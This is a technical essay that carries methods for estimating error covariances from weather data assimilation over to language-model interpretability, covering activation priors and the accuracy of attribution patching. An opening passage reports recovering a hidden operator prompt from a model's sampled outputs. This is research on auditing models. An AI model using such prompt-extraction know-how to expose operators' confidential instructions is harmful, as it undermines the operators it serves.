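Hu and colleagues studied how to recover a hidden prompt from sampled text. In their theory, with unlimited samples, no other prompt fits as well as the true one. To test recovery, they instructed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to love a certain animal, had it continue sequences of numbers, and searched for a prompt that explained 10,000 of its replies. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal, though in different words from the original. On new samples, its average loss was 0.437, compared with 0.410 for the true prompt. Lower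 loss means a better fit, so the search had failed to find the best prompt.

A paraphrase of the prompt may be enough for an investigator who wants to learn what the operator told the model. But it gives only an approximation of the activations, because injectivity implies that a differently worded prompt almost surely produces a different final vector. The theorem guarantees only that the distance between the two vectors is not zero, so the size of the difference has to be measured.

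## Estimating error covariances from data

An investigator who recovers only a paraphrase of a hidden prompt can run the model on it and use the resulting activations as a first guess. The formula for updating that guess with other evidence requires B, the covariance of the guess's errors. Weather forecasters also need B, but they cannot measure it directly because nobody knows the true state of the atmosphere. Fisher, in *Background Error Covariance Modelling*, describes two ways to estimate it. Forecasters can extract information about the errors from the innovations or study a substitute quantity whose statistics should resemble those of the errors.

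### The cost of a wrong correlation

In the earlier example with two variables, wrongly assuming an error correlation of 0.5 raised the unmeasured variable's error variance from 4 to 4.8, while the method reported a fall to 3.2. For any assumed correlation a and true correlation t, the actual variance after the update is

4 − 6.4at + 3.2a²

When a is positive, this is below 4 only if t is more than half of a. An assumed correlation of 0.5 therefore helps if the true correlation is above 0.25 and does harm if it is below. The innovations cannot be used to detect a wrong correlation, because they involve only the first variable. Their variance is 5 whatever the correlation, with 4 from the background and 1 from the instrument.

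### Differences between forecasts

The best-known substitute for background error is the difference between two forecasts of different lengths for the same moment. Forecasters call this the NMC method, after the US National Meteorological Center, where Parrish and Derber introduced it in 1992. Fowler (2026), in *Building blocks of Data assimilation*, gives the example of a 30-hour and a 6-hour forecast:

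B ≈ ½ E[(x₃₀ − x₆)(x₃₀ − x₆)ᵀ]

Here E is the average over many dates. The factor is ½ because the difference between two independent errors with the same covariance has twice that covariance.

Real forecast errors don't fit this assumption well. The two forecasts differ only because new observations arrived between their starting times. Few arrive over a poorly observed ocean, so the forecasts stay close together there even if both are badly wrong. The method therefore makes B too small where the background is least reliable. The forecasts are also longer than the one that supplies the background, and Fisher shows that this makes the estimated correlations too broad. The method is attractive because a forecasting centre already has the forecasts in its archive. ECMWF used it until October 1999.

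A cruder version, the "Canadian quick" method, uses a single long run of the model. It takes the difference between states a fixed time apart, again divided by √2, as a sample of background error. Forecasters can do this before they have an assimilation system. These differences measure how much the model's weather varies over time, so the method relies on background errors having patterns similar to that variation.

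### What innovations can separate

Forecasters can calculate the covariance of the innovations, d = y − Hxᵇ, from their records. Under the usual assumptions it equals HBHᵀ + R, so it gives only the sum of the background and observation terms. Suppose the innovations for one directly measured quantity have a variance of 5. This is equally consistent with B = 4 and R = 1 or with B = 1 and R = 4. The correct gain is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so an innovation of 3 should move the estimate by 2.4 or 0.6.

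In 1986, Hollingsworth and Lönnberg used the distance between weather balloon stations in North America to separate background error from measurement error. They assumed that the measurement errors of different balloons are uncorrelated, whereas background errors at neighbouring stations are usually similar. The covariance of the innovations at two stations a distance r apart is therefore the background covariance B(r), while the variance at a single station is B(0) + R. Forecasters plot the covariance against distance and extend the curve back to zero distance to estimate B(0). If the variance at a single station is 5 and the curve meets the axis at 4, then B(0) = 4 and R = 1.

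This method requires a dense network of similar instruments, so it works best in well-observed areas, where B matters least. It also estimates background errors in the quantities the instruments measure rather than in the model's variables. If the measurement errors are correlated in space, the method wrongly counts the correlated part as background error.

Desroziers, Berre and colleagues (2005), in *Diagnosis of observation, background, and analysis error statistics in observation space*, proposed checks that also use the analysis:

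E[(y − Hxᵃ)(y − Hxᵇ)ᵀ] = R

E[(Hxᵃ − Hxᵇ)(y − Hxᵇ)ᵀ] = HBHᵀ

These estimates require almost no extra computation, because every assimilation system already produces the quantities they use. But the equations hold only if the analysis used the correct gain. For a single measured quantity, an innovation d moves the analysis by Kd and leaves a misfit of (1 − K)d. With an innovation variance of 5, the estimates are therefore 5(1 − K) for R and 5K for B. If the forecaster assumed a gain of 0.5, both estimates are 2.5, whether the true values of R and B are 4 and 1 or 1 and 4. Repeating the calculation with the new values gives a gain of 0.5 again, so the estimates stay the same.

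Ménard, Yang and Rochon (2009), in *Convergence and stability of estimated error variances derived from assimilation residuals*, prove that this scheme always settles after one step, on a division that depends on the starting guess. They also tested whether the scheme would work if the two kinds of error had different spatial patterns. On a simulated circle 40,000 km around, they gave the background errors a correlation length of 300 km and made the observation errors uncorrelated. When the scheme had to estimate the correlations as well as the variances, it still found the wrong division at large scales and wrongly estimated that the observation errors were spatially correlated. When they imposed the true correlations and left only the two variances unknown, it found the right values. When they imposed wrong correlations, it settled on a single but incorrect answer.

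Successive observations can also supply the missing structure. *A Review of Innovation-Based Methods to Jointly Estimate Model and Observation Error* (Tandeo, Ailliot and colleagues, 2018) describes methods that compare each innovation with the previous one. Suppose the model multiplies every error by 0.8 between observation times and the forecaster uses a gain of 0.5. The average product of successive innovations is then 0.8 × (B − 0.5 × 5), which is 1.2 if B = 4 and −1.2 if B = 1. If B = 4, the forecaster corrects too little, so part of the error remains at the next observation. If B = 1, the forecaster overcorrects, and the next innovation tends to have the opposite sign. This comparison works only if each observation's error is independent of the previous one.

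Another solution is to add a third source of data. If three estimates of the same quantity have independent errors with variances V₁, V₂ and V₃, the variance of the difference between any two is the sum of their variances. That gives three equations, and their solution for the first is

V₁ = ½(D₁₂ + D₁₃ − D₂₃)

where D₁₂ is the variance of the difference between estimates 1 and 2. Suppose the third source has an error variance of 2. If B = 4 and R = 1, the three differences have variances 5, 6 and 3, and the formula gives V₁ = 4. Vogel and Ménard (2023), in *How far can the statistical error estimation problem be closed*, generalize the count. The number of unknown error covariances, including those between sources, always exceeds the number of measurable ones by the number of sources. More data therefore never remove the need for assumptions, though with more than three sources some of the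 dependencies become measurable.

The same arithmetic could apply to three probes that read one property from a network's activations, but probes trained on the same examples probably share some errors. If the errors of two probes have a positive covariance c, the formula underestimates the error variance of each by c and overestimates the third probe's by c, which favors the two that make the same mistakes.

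### Ensembles, localization and inflation

After 1999, ECMWF estimated B from parallel analyses with randomly perturbed inputs. In the version Fisher describes, forecasters run two analyses at a time, and the differences between the two sets of backgrounds have the same correlations as background error and twice its variance. The NMC method underestimates B over poorly observed regions, but this method does not, because the differences there keep growing until observations limit them. However, the random errors must have realistic statistics, so the forecaster needs to know R beforehand. The method can also amplify errors in the system. If the system produces too many fast gravity waves, the ensemble correctly shows large errors in them, the new B allows larger corrections to them, and the next analyses contain even more of them.

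With N forecasts x₁ to x_N and their average x̄, the ensemble estimate is

B ≈ (1/(N − 1)) Σₖ (xₖ − x̄)(xₖ − x̄)ᵀ

In an ensemble of N members, two variables with unrelated errors will still show some correlation by chance, typically about 1/√(N − 1), which is 0.14 for 50 members. The estimated covariance matrix for 50 members also has a rank of at most 49, because the 50 differences from the average add up to zero. Every correction is therefore a mixture of at most 49 patterns, even though the state may have a billion variables.

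By the formula for the two-variable example, a single chance correlation of 0.14 adds only about 0.07 to an error variance of 4. But suppose instruments measure 30 variables, all unrelated to the unmeasured one and to each other, and the forecaster estimates their correlations with it from the ensemble. The unmeasured variable's actual error variance rises from 4 to about 6, while the variance calculated by the method falls to about 2. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) identifies both effects, worse estimates and overconfidence in them, in ensemble filters.

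*Localization* suppresses these chance correlations. The forecaster multiplies each entry of the ensemble covariance by a factor that is 1 at zero distance and falls to 0 at a chosen cut-off. This also raises the rank of the matrix. In the extreme case where only the diagonal remains, the matrix has full rank as long as no variance is zero. The method relies on real correlations fading with distance. According to Carrassi and colleagues, they fade exponentially in geophysical systems. *Performance analysis of local ensemble Kalman filter* (2017) finds that with localization, the number of members needed grows with the logarithm of the number of variables. For a fixed cut-off, that logarithm only triples when the number of variables rises from a thousand to a billion.

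*Inflation* deals with an ensemble whose spread is too small. An underestimated B leads to an underestimated analysis error, which makes the next B smaller still, until the filter ignores the observations. Forecasters call this filter divergence. The simplest remedy multiplies B by a factor λ, which they can estimate from the innovations:

λ = (dᵀd − tr R)/tr(HBHᵀ)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. If squared innovations average 5, R is 1 and the ensemble gives a variance of 2, then λ is 2. If R were really 4, the correct factor would be 0.5, so the identification problem returns here as well. Tandeo and colleagues report that a single factor inflates too much where data are sparse and too little where they are dense. Other methods add variance to the diagonal, or restore part of the spread that the analysis has just removed. They find this last approach the most effective in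 practice.

An estimate can be accurate even when its spread is wrong. In a one-variable simulation, Tandeo and colleagues made the model and observation error variances too small by the same factor. The gain depends only on the ratio of the two variances, so the estimates were as accurate as with the true variances. But the 95% intervals contained the truth only 36% of the time.

### Learned weather models in an ensemble filter

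Neural networks trained on past weather now produce forecasts quickly enough for very large ensembles, which would reduce the sampling noise, but the covariances of those ensembles could still be wrong. Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024) tested them in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, using an 80-member ensemble Kalman filter and real observations. They assimilated only surface pressure, every six hours, so every correction to wind, temperature and humidity had to come from the ensemble's covariances.

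They compared a conventional model, the US Unified Forecast System (UFS), with five learned models from 2023 and 2024. GraphCast, PanguWeather and SFNO are pure networks. The other two are versions of NeuralGCM, which combines a physical core with a network; one is deterministic and the other includes random variations. All the learned models except the random NeuralGCM became unstable within four weeks. The random version lasted the full two months. Its errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which lies roughly halfway up through the atmosphere's mass, were larger than those of the UFS, by about 20% according to the paper's results and 30–40% according to its conclusions.

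Slivinski and colleagues smoothed GraphCast's corrections to test whether instability was the only problem. The cycle then stayed stable and matched the surface pressure observations about as well as the UFS did, but its errors at 500 hectopascals were nearly three times as large. The correlation between surface pressure and the height above it had quickly become too weak for the observations to correct the upper air much. The other two pure networks also lost this correlation. The deterministic NeuralGCM seems to have failed for a different reason, since its corrections showed the wave patterns typical of numerical instability.

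Slivinski and colleagues also assimilated a single pressure reading in the North Pacific and tracked its effect for six hours. The UFS produced a gravity wave that spread out from the site. SFNO produced a weak one and GraphCast none, and in both networks the change reached too high into the atmosphere. They conclude that training a network for low average forecast error does not teach it how small differences grow. The survival of one randomized model suggests that a different kind of training can help, but that model also had a coarser grid and a physical core, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

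Researchers can also train a network to help estimate a covariance. Bonavita and Laloyaux (2022), in *Estimating Model Error Covariances with Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to predict the error that ECMWF's forecast model accumulates over 12 hours. They ran it over four months and calculated the model-error covariance Q from its predictions. The horizontal correlations were about twice as broad as those in the operational Q, partly because the training data were coarse. A network that predicts the average error for given conditions leaves out the random part, so a covariance calculated from its predictions mainly describes the systematic errors, which were the ones Bonavita and Laloyaux wanted.

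These results concern forecast fields, not hidden activations, but they are relevant to case (b), in which an investigator sees only a language model's outputs. Without the model's weights, the investigator might train a substitute model and estimate B from an ensemble of its activations. Slivinski's filtered GraphCast shows that a substitute can match the observed quantities well and still have the wrong covariances between them and the unobserved ones.

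### Two covariances for activations

An investigator who has the weights can sample background error directly, which no forecaster can do. They take prompts they know in full, conceal part of each, and make a first guess of the activations from the rest. They then run the model on the complete prompt and subtract its exact activations from the guess. With a few thousand of these samples, they can estimate B without any of the substitutes above, provided that the errors on these prompts resemble those on the prompt of interest.

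This B differs from the covariance of activations recorded over many inputs. Suppose that half of all texts are English and half are French, and that an activation averages 3 for English and −3 for French, with a variance of 1 within each language. Its variance over all texts is 10, but an investigator who can see that a text is English will guess 3, and the error variance of that guess is 1.

Using the wrong variance for the first guess makes the estimate less accurate. If a measurement has an error variance of 1, the correct gain for the English text is ½, which leaves an error variance of 0.5. With the variance over all texts, the gain becomes 10/11, which gives a good first guess almost no weight and leaves an actual error variance of 0.83.

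The previous section described a covariance over 200 prompts, from *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, as a measurement of B. This is accurate only for someone who knows nothing about the prompt and guesses the overall average. For anyone who can see part of the text, it measures variation instead of error, like the Canadian quick method. If it was computed from one vector per prompt, it can show variation in at most 199 of the 4,096 directions, just as a covariance computed from 50 forecasts has a rank of at most 49.

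To estimate B for one conversation, the investigator could draw many plausible hidden prompts, run the model on each together with the visible text, and calculate the covariance of the resulting activations. This is the ensemble method with an exact model, so it needs no term for model error. Its accuracy would depend on how realistic the prompts are, just as Fisher's ensemble depends on realistic random errors. This is an inference from how the method works and would need testing on prompts the investigator knows.

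### Activations that are not Gaussian

A covariance matrix describes a distribution completely only if the distribution is Gaussian. Activations may be far from Gaussian, for instance if a coordinate stays near zero for most tokens and becomes very large for a few. Suppose it is 0 for 99% of tokens and 100 for the rest, so its mean is 1 and its variance is 99. If a measurement with an error variance of 99 reads 50, the gain is ½ and the update formula gives 25.5, a value the coordinate never takes. Under Bayes' rule with the real distribution, the odds remain 99 to 1 for zero, because the reading is equally far from 0 and 100.

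A few coordinates with very large values can also dominate a covariance matrix. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation puts them all on a common scale but doesn't change the shape of their distributions, so the coordinate in the example would still have only two possible values.

In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained networks to model the distribution of activations itself. They recorded a billion activation vectors from the middle layer of Llama models reading web text, and scaled each coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. They then trained *diffusion models*, which are networks that learn to turn noise into realistic samples. In training, each network receives a mixture (1 − t)z₀ + tε of a real activation z₀ and Gaussian noise ε, where t lies between 0 and 1, and learns to predict ε − z₀. To generate a new activation,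 it starts from pure noise and follows its predictions backward in small steps.

Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance to compare 50,000 generated activations with real ones. For the smaller Llama model, which has about a billion parameters, the distance was 0.53 for their best diffusion model, 1.99 for reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder, and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. The diffusion model has 3.3 billion parameters, so it is larger than the language model, though it models the activations of only one layer. The Fréchet distance compares only means and covariances, so a Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score very well. This test therefore can't show whether the diffusion model learned the non-Gaussian shape of the distribution.

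Another of their tests is closer to data assimilation. They mixed real activations from the 8-billion-parameter model with an equal amount of noise, had the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps, and put the results back into the language model. To a forecaster, the noisy vector is an observation whose error variance equals each coordinate's natural variance, and the diffusion model supplies the prior. The language model's prediction loss rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for the autoencoder's reconstructions.

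The learned prior evidently restores much of what the language model uses to make predictions. But the score measures only the effect on predictions, so a restored activation could differ from the original in ways that hardly affect the next word. Running the same test with a Gaussian prior of equal covariance would show how much of the benefit comes from the shape of the learned distribution beyond its covariance.

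As a source of background errors, the diffusion model has the same limitation as a covariance computed over all inputs. It learned from single tokens without the surrounding text, so it describes which activations are typical in general. Estimating the errors of one particular first guess would require a version that also takes the visible text as input. The general version suits tasks with no particular first guess. Luo and colleagues pushed activations in a chosen direction to change the language model's behaviour, then used the diffusion model to repair them, which made the resulting text more fluent. They also suggest that it could flag unusual activations.

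### Localization without physical distance

Covariance estimates need localization less often for networks than for weather models, because samples are easier to obtain. With 100,000 unrelated prompts, chance correlations shrink to about 0.003, and the estimated covariance of a 4,096-number vector can have full rank. Tokens from the same document are related, so a billion tokens provide less information than a billion independent samples. Samples are too few again when the state covers a whole text, since 1,000 tokens with 4,096 numbers each make about four million variables in a single layer. They are also too few when each plausible hidden prompt takes a long search to find, so that the ensemble has only a few dozen members.

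The coordinates in a layer are numbered arbitrarily, so neighbouring coordinates may be unrelated. Position in the text is a more natural measure of distance, but a hidden instruction at the start can affect every later token. If the investigator has guessed that instruction wrongly, the errors at the first and last visible words may be truly correlated, and localization by position would remove that correlation.

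Some methods use the size of the correlations instead. *Numerical study of high-dimensional covariance estimation and localization for data assimilation* (Gilpin, Morzfeld and Lin, 2025) compares several of these with ordinary localization. One replaces each correlation C by C|C|ᵃ, where the power a is tuned. With a = 1, a correlation of 0.14 shrinks to 0.02 and one of 0.8 to 0.64. Another, thresholding, sets every small entry to zero, but the result may not be a valid covariance matrix, because it can imply negative variances for some combinations of variables. Both methods would shrink or remove weak but real correlations.

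Gilpin and colleagues designed their tests to be hard for distance-based localization, with complicated correlations and unknown model parameters that have no location. Almost every method reduced the errors greatly, but distance-based localization usually reduced them most, and the alternatives that did better were only slightly better. The results are encouraging for activations because correcting by correlation size was much better than no correction, but all the tests used simulated physical systems.

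Knowledge of how the variables influence each other can also replace distance. Carrassi and colleagues cite a system that estimates carbon dioxide along with the weather and sets the error correlations between the gas and every weather variable except wind to zero. *A graph clustering approach to localization for adaptive covariance tuning* (2020) groups variables automatically, according to how the observation operator connects them to the observations. For a network, backpropagation gives these connections exactly, so an investigator could group activations that influence the same outputs. Activations in different groups may still have correlated errors if they depend on the same missing piece of the prompt, so the investigator would need to check the grouping against errors on known prompts.

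A change of variables may make localization unnecessary. Forecasters often look for a matrix U with UUᵀ ≈ B and write each correction as U times a list of new variables whose errors are uncorrelated. In Fowler's example, the thickness of a layer of air depends on its temperature, so the new variables are the temperature and the part of the thickness that temperature doesn't explain. U comes from known physics in that example, but researchers would have to learn it for a neural network, as they have for weather with autoencoders whose codes have a nearly diagonal error covariance.

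The investigator can also combine the two activation covariances. Forecasters often add about 75% of a fixed, long-term covariance to 25% of the current ensemble's, which fills in the directions that a small ensemble misses. For activations, the long-term part could come from many prompts and the current part from a few plausible hidden prompts. The long-term part would first need scaling down, because the variation in activations across all texts is larger than the likely error in the first guess for one text. The investigator could use errors on known prompts to set the scaling and the weights.

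## Perturbation tests of linear approximations

4D-Var relies on a tangent linear model and its adjoint, which are accurate only for small changes, so forecasters test both before using them. The same tests apply to neural networks, because researchers use gradients to predict the effect of replacing one activation with another.

### Two routine tests

Let f(x) be the state that the full model reaches from x, and let M be the tangent linear matrix at x. The *tangent linear test* takes a perturbation δx, shrinks it by a factor a, and compares the model's actual response with the linear prediction:

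f(x + aδx) − f(x) ≈ aMδx

If M is correct, the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as a shrinks. When a becomes too small, the ratio moves away from 1 again because the computer is subtracting two nearly equal numbers and rounding errors dominate the result.

The *adjoint test* checks that the code for Mᵀ really is the transpose of the code for M. For any vectors δx and v, the two inner products must agree:

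(Mδx)·v = δx·(Mᵀv)

In an earlier example, M had the rows (1, ½) and (0, 1). With δx = (2, 4) and v = (3, 1), Mδx is (4, 4), so (Mδx)·v is 16. Mᵀv is (3, 2.5), so δx·(Mᵀv) is also 16. A programmer who forgot to transpose M would get 11 for the second product.

The adjoint test needs no step size, so its result is clear. According to *From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (2026), it catches mistakes such as an off-by-one time index or a grid boundary that the forward and backward codes treat differently. *An Introduction to Adjoint Problems* (2024) recommends applying it at every intermediate step, which shows where the fault is. *Building the Tangent and Adjoint codes of the Ocean General Circulation Model* (2007) reports a test of a global ocean model over 1,000 time steps, in which the two inner products agreed to 13 digits. A third value, calculated from finite differences, agreed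 less well because finite differences are approximate.

The adjoint test cannot show that M itself is right. If the programmer had typed ¼ instead of ½ in both codes, both sides would equal 13. The tangent linear test would catch that mistake, but it doesn't show whether the approximation holds for large perturbations. *MITgcm-AD v2* (2024), which describes derivative code for an ocean and atmosphere model, lists three reasons an adjoint's predictions can differ from the full model's response. The code may contain mistakes, the programmers may have deliberately simplified difficult parts of the model, or the response may not be linear. Passing both tests is good evidence against the first two, but the response to a large perturbation may still be nonlinear.

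Automatic differentiation makes coding mistakes less likely for a neural network. *Implementation of tangent linear and adjoint models for neural networks* (2026) describes software that obtains Mᵀv by taking the inner product of the network's output with v and backpropagating this number to the input. The tests confirm that the derivatives are correct for the network, but a learned weather model's derivatives may still differ from those of the physics.

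### One tanh unit

Suppose a network has a single unit that computes tanh(x), an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Its slope at x = 0 is 1, so if x increases from 0 to 0.1, the linear prediction is that the output also increases by 0.1. The actual increase is 0.0997, so the prediction is off by about 0.3%. If x increases from 0 to 2, the linear prediction is an increase of 2, but the output increases by only 0.96.

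At x = 3 the function is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.01. For a change of −3, the linear prediction is −0.03, but the output actually changes by −0.995. The tangent linear test in this direction gives the following results:

| Factor a | Actual change | Linear prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.995 | −0.0296 | 34 |
| 0.1 | −0.00405 | −0.00296 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | −0.000305 | −0.000296 | 1.03 |

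The ratio approaches 1, so the derivative passes. The adjoint test also passes, because a single number is its own transpose. Yet the linear prediction for the full change is too small by a factor of 34. A linear approximation can therefore overestimate or underestimate an effect, depending on where the derivative is taken.

### How 4D-Var copes with nonlinear models

The usual remedy is to linearize again after each correction, as ECMWF does. *4D-Var using Hessian approximation and backpropagation* (Solvik, Penny and Hoyer, 2024) calls each round of linearization and correction an *outer loop*, and the search for a correction within it an *inner loop*. The method uses the full model to measure how well a state fits the observations and the linear model only to find the next correction.

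Suppose the unit's output is 0.9 and we want its input. If we start from 0, where the slope is 1, the first correction gives 0.90. Linearizing again at each new value gives 1.28, 1.44 and 1.47, which is correct to two decimal places. If we start from 3, the first correction leads to −6.6, where the function is so flat that the next correction is in the hundreds of thousands. Solvik and colleagues note that this type of search can fail if the first guess is poor. A background term helps by penalizing such large jumps, and we can also shorten any step that makes the fit worse.

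Forecasters also limit the length of the window, because small errors in chaotic systems grow roughly exponentially and eventually become too large for the linear model. Suppose a model doubles an angle at every step and an instrument measures its sine. The true starting angle is 0, but the first guess is 0.01. After three steps, the linear prediction for the error in the reading is 0.08, and the actual error is almost the same. After seven steps, the prediction is 1.28 and the actual error is 0.96. After nine, they are 5.12 and −0.92, so the prediction has the wrong sign. Making the first guess ten times more accurate postpones the breakdown by only about three steps.

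A long window also adds false minima to the cost function. In this example, a reading of 0 after nine steps fits every starting angle that is a multiple of π/512, or about 0.006. A downhill search from the first guess of 0.01 stops at 0.0123, which is further from the truth. In *On Extending the Limits of Variational Assimilation in Nonlinear Chaotic Systems*, Pires, Vautard and Talagrand (1996) proposed lengthening the window in stages and following the minimum as it moves. Only one starting angle near the first guess fits a reading after three steps. If that reading is accurate to 0.01, it places the starting angle within about 0.001 of the truth, and a nine-step search from there finds the right minimum. Variational annealing, described earlier, similarly follows a minimum while tightening the layer rule.

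Another approach is to simplify the physics in the linear model. If rain starts only above a certain humidity, the derivative just below that threshold is zero, so the linear model misses the rain that slightly more moisture would cause. A smoother formula has a nonzero slope there. The simplified model no longer passes the tangent linear test against the full model, because the smoothing makes its slope wrong for tiny changes, but it can be more accurate for changes of realistic size.

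### Replacing an activation in a language model

A language model's layers contain two kinds of component. *Attention heads* move information between tokens, and *MLPs* (multilayer perceptrons) process each token separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the *residual stream*. To find out which components matter for a behaviour, researchers use *activation patching*, which compares two similar prompts. For example, "After Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to" should continue with "Mary". If Mary does the giving, the answer becomes "John". The procedure is as follows:

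1. Run the model on the second prompt and record a component's activation, h′.
2. Run it on the first prompt, record the same component's activation, h, and calculate a score such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
3. Run the first prompt again, but replace h with h′ and let the later layers recompute their activations.
4. Take the change in the score as the component's effect.

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. *Attribution patching*, proposed by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on both prompts, backpropagates the score to get its gradient g with respect to each activation, and calculates g·(h′ − h), where h and h′ are the activation's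 values on the two prompts.

Comparing the two methods amounts to a tangent linear test with the scaling factor a fixed at 1. It therefore measures the error for a change of the size that matters, which the forecasters' test does not measure.

### How well the estimates agree

In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that attribution patching was useful for selecting connections between components, although its scores explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and overestimated them by about a factor of two on average. A method can identify the important connections without measuring their effects accurately, so the weak agreement does not contradict the title's claim.

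*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) compared estimated and measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. The table gives the correlations for attribution patching (AtP) and for the paper's correction, RelP.

| Model | Residual stream: AtP / RelP | Attention: AtP / RelP | MLP: AtP / RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
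| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

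Attribution patching usually works well for attention outputs and less well elsewhere, but the exceptions are large. Correlation is also unaffected by scale, so it would be 1 even if every estimate were twice the true value.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured attribution patching's average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of the true effects. The error was between 7% and 69% across 14 combinations of model and task. It was larger for recalling facts (42–69%) than for tasks like the one about Mary and John (15–22%). This comparison is not quite fair, because the factual prompts differed by a random token and the others by a swapped name, so the activation changes may have differed in kind and size.

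The error also depends on the layer, but not in the same way in every model. In GPT-2 Small, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found especially poor estimates at the first MLP. In Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang's warning score for unreliable estimates was highest in layers 11 to 15, which are important for identifying the right name. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested attribution patching on π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. Overall, the estimates did not correlate significantly with the measured effects (r = 0.09). For most types of change, they followed the measured effects fairly well in early layers but increasingly underestimated them in later ones. One might expect the opposite, because changes from early layers pass through more nonlinear steps. Researchers therefore need to measure the error in each new model.

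### Where the gradient goes wrong

Saturated attention is one cause of these errors. An attention head gives each earlier token a score, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two tokens whose scores differ by d, the larger weight is ½(1 + tanh(d/2)), so a difference of 6 corresponds to the tanh unit at x = 3. If patching makes the scores equal, the weight falls by 0.50, but the gradient gives a fall of only 0.015. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model. For all the heads together, this takes less computation than two ordinary runs.

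A linear approximation can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, so its total effect is 1. If the gradient estimates the indirect effect as a decrease of 10 instead of 9, the total estimate is zero and the component seems irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. This disrupts the cancellations but requires one backward pass per layer.

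Normalization can also make a linear approximation inaccurate, because removing one large contribution to the residual stream magnifies all the others. If we divide the vector (10, 1) by its length, the second number becomes 0.10. If a patch removes the 10 before we normalize, the second number becomes 1. It has increased by 0.90, but the gradient at the original vector predicts an increase of 0.10.

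Researchers long suspected that normalization was a main cause of attribution patching's errors. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) tested this by replacing the input-dependent divisors in GPT-2's normalization with constants and briefly retraining the model. A simpler method estimates each attention head's direct effect on the output by treating the divisor as fixed. In GPT-2 Small, its average error was 49% before the change and zero afterward. Attribution patching's estimates for the residual stream did not improve, however, so normalization cannot be the only cause of their errors, though the retrained model may have learned to rely more on other nonlinear steps.

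Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. The final score's curvature with respect to a neuron's value was 2 to 66 times larger than the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimate raised the error above 750%.

### What better approximations gain

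*Integrated gradients* averages the gradient at several points between h and h′ instead of using only the gradient at h. For the tanh unit going from 3 to 0, gradients at 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 give an estimated change in output of −0.994, compared with the true −0.995. With enough points the method is exact, but every component needs its own path and several backward passes.

Zhang and Wang instead add the curvature of the whole network along the direction of the patch. Their estimate is g·δ + ½δᵀHδ, where δ = h′ − h and H is the matrix of the score's second derivatives. One extra backward pass computes Hδ without storing H. For the tanh unit at 3, this changes the estimate from −0.03 to −0.12, which is still far too small in magnitude. They therefore also split the patch into smaller steps and recompute the gradient and curvature at each one, much as an outer loop repeats the linearization. The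 table compares the errors by the same measure as before.

| Model and task | Gradient only | Curvature, one step | Curvature, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% | 3% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% | not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 52% | 43% | 41% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53% | 50% | 49% | not run |

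On Pythia-410M, the patch was so large that a single curvature correction overshot and doubled the error. Integrated gradients would have taken about 25 days on one graphics processor for each Llama task. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, both methods that follow the path stop at an error of about 41%. Since both should converge to the true effect, their close agreement suggests that curvature is not the main source of the remaining error. That error might arise because the change they follow differs from the one that activation patching makes.

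Zhang and Wang also use the curvature to flag unreliable estimates. Their score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the gradient estimate, and they recommend checking components that score above 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that bad. For the tanh unit at 3 with a change of −3, the score is about 3, well above the threshold. At 0 the curvature is zero, so the score for a change of 2 is zero, even though the prediction is about twice the true change.

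RelP changes the rules for computing gradients. For an activation function, it replaces the slope at the current value with the ratio of output to input. It treats the divisor in normalization as a constant, and it halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that both depend on the patched value. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, explain the halving with the product of 12 and 15. If a patch sets both factors to zero, the product falls by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360 because it counts the change once for each factor.

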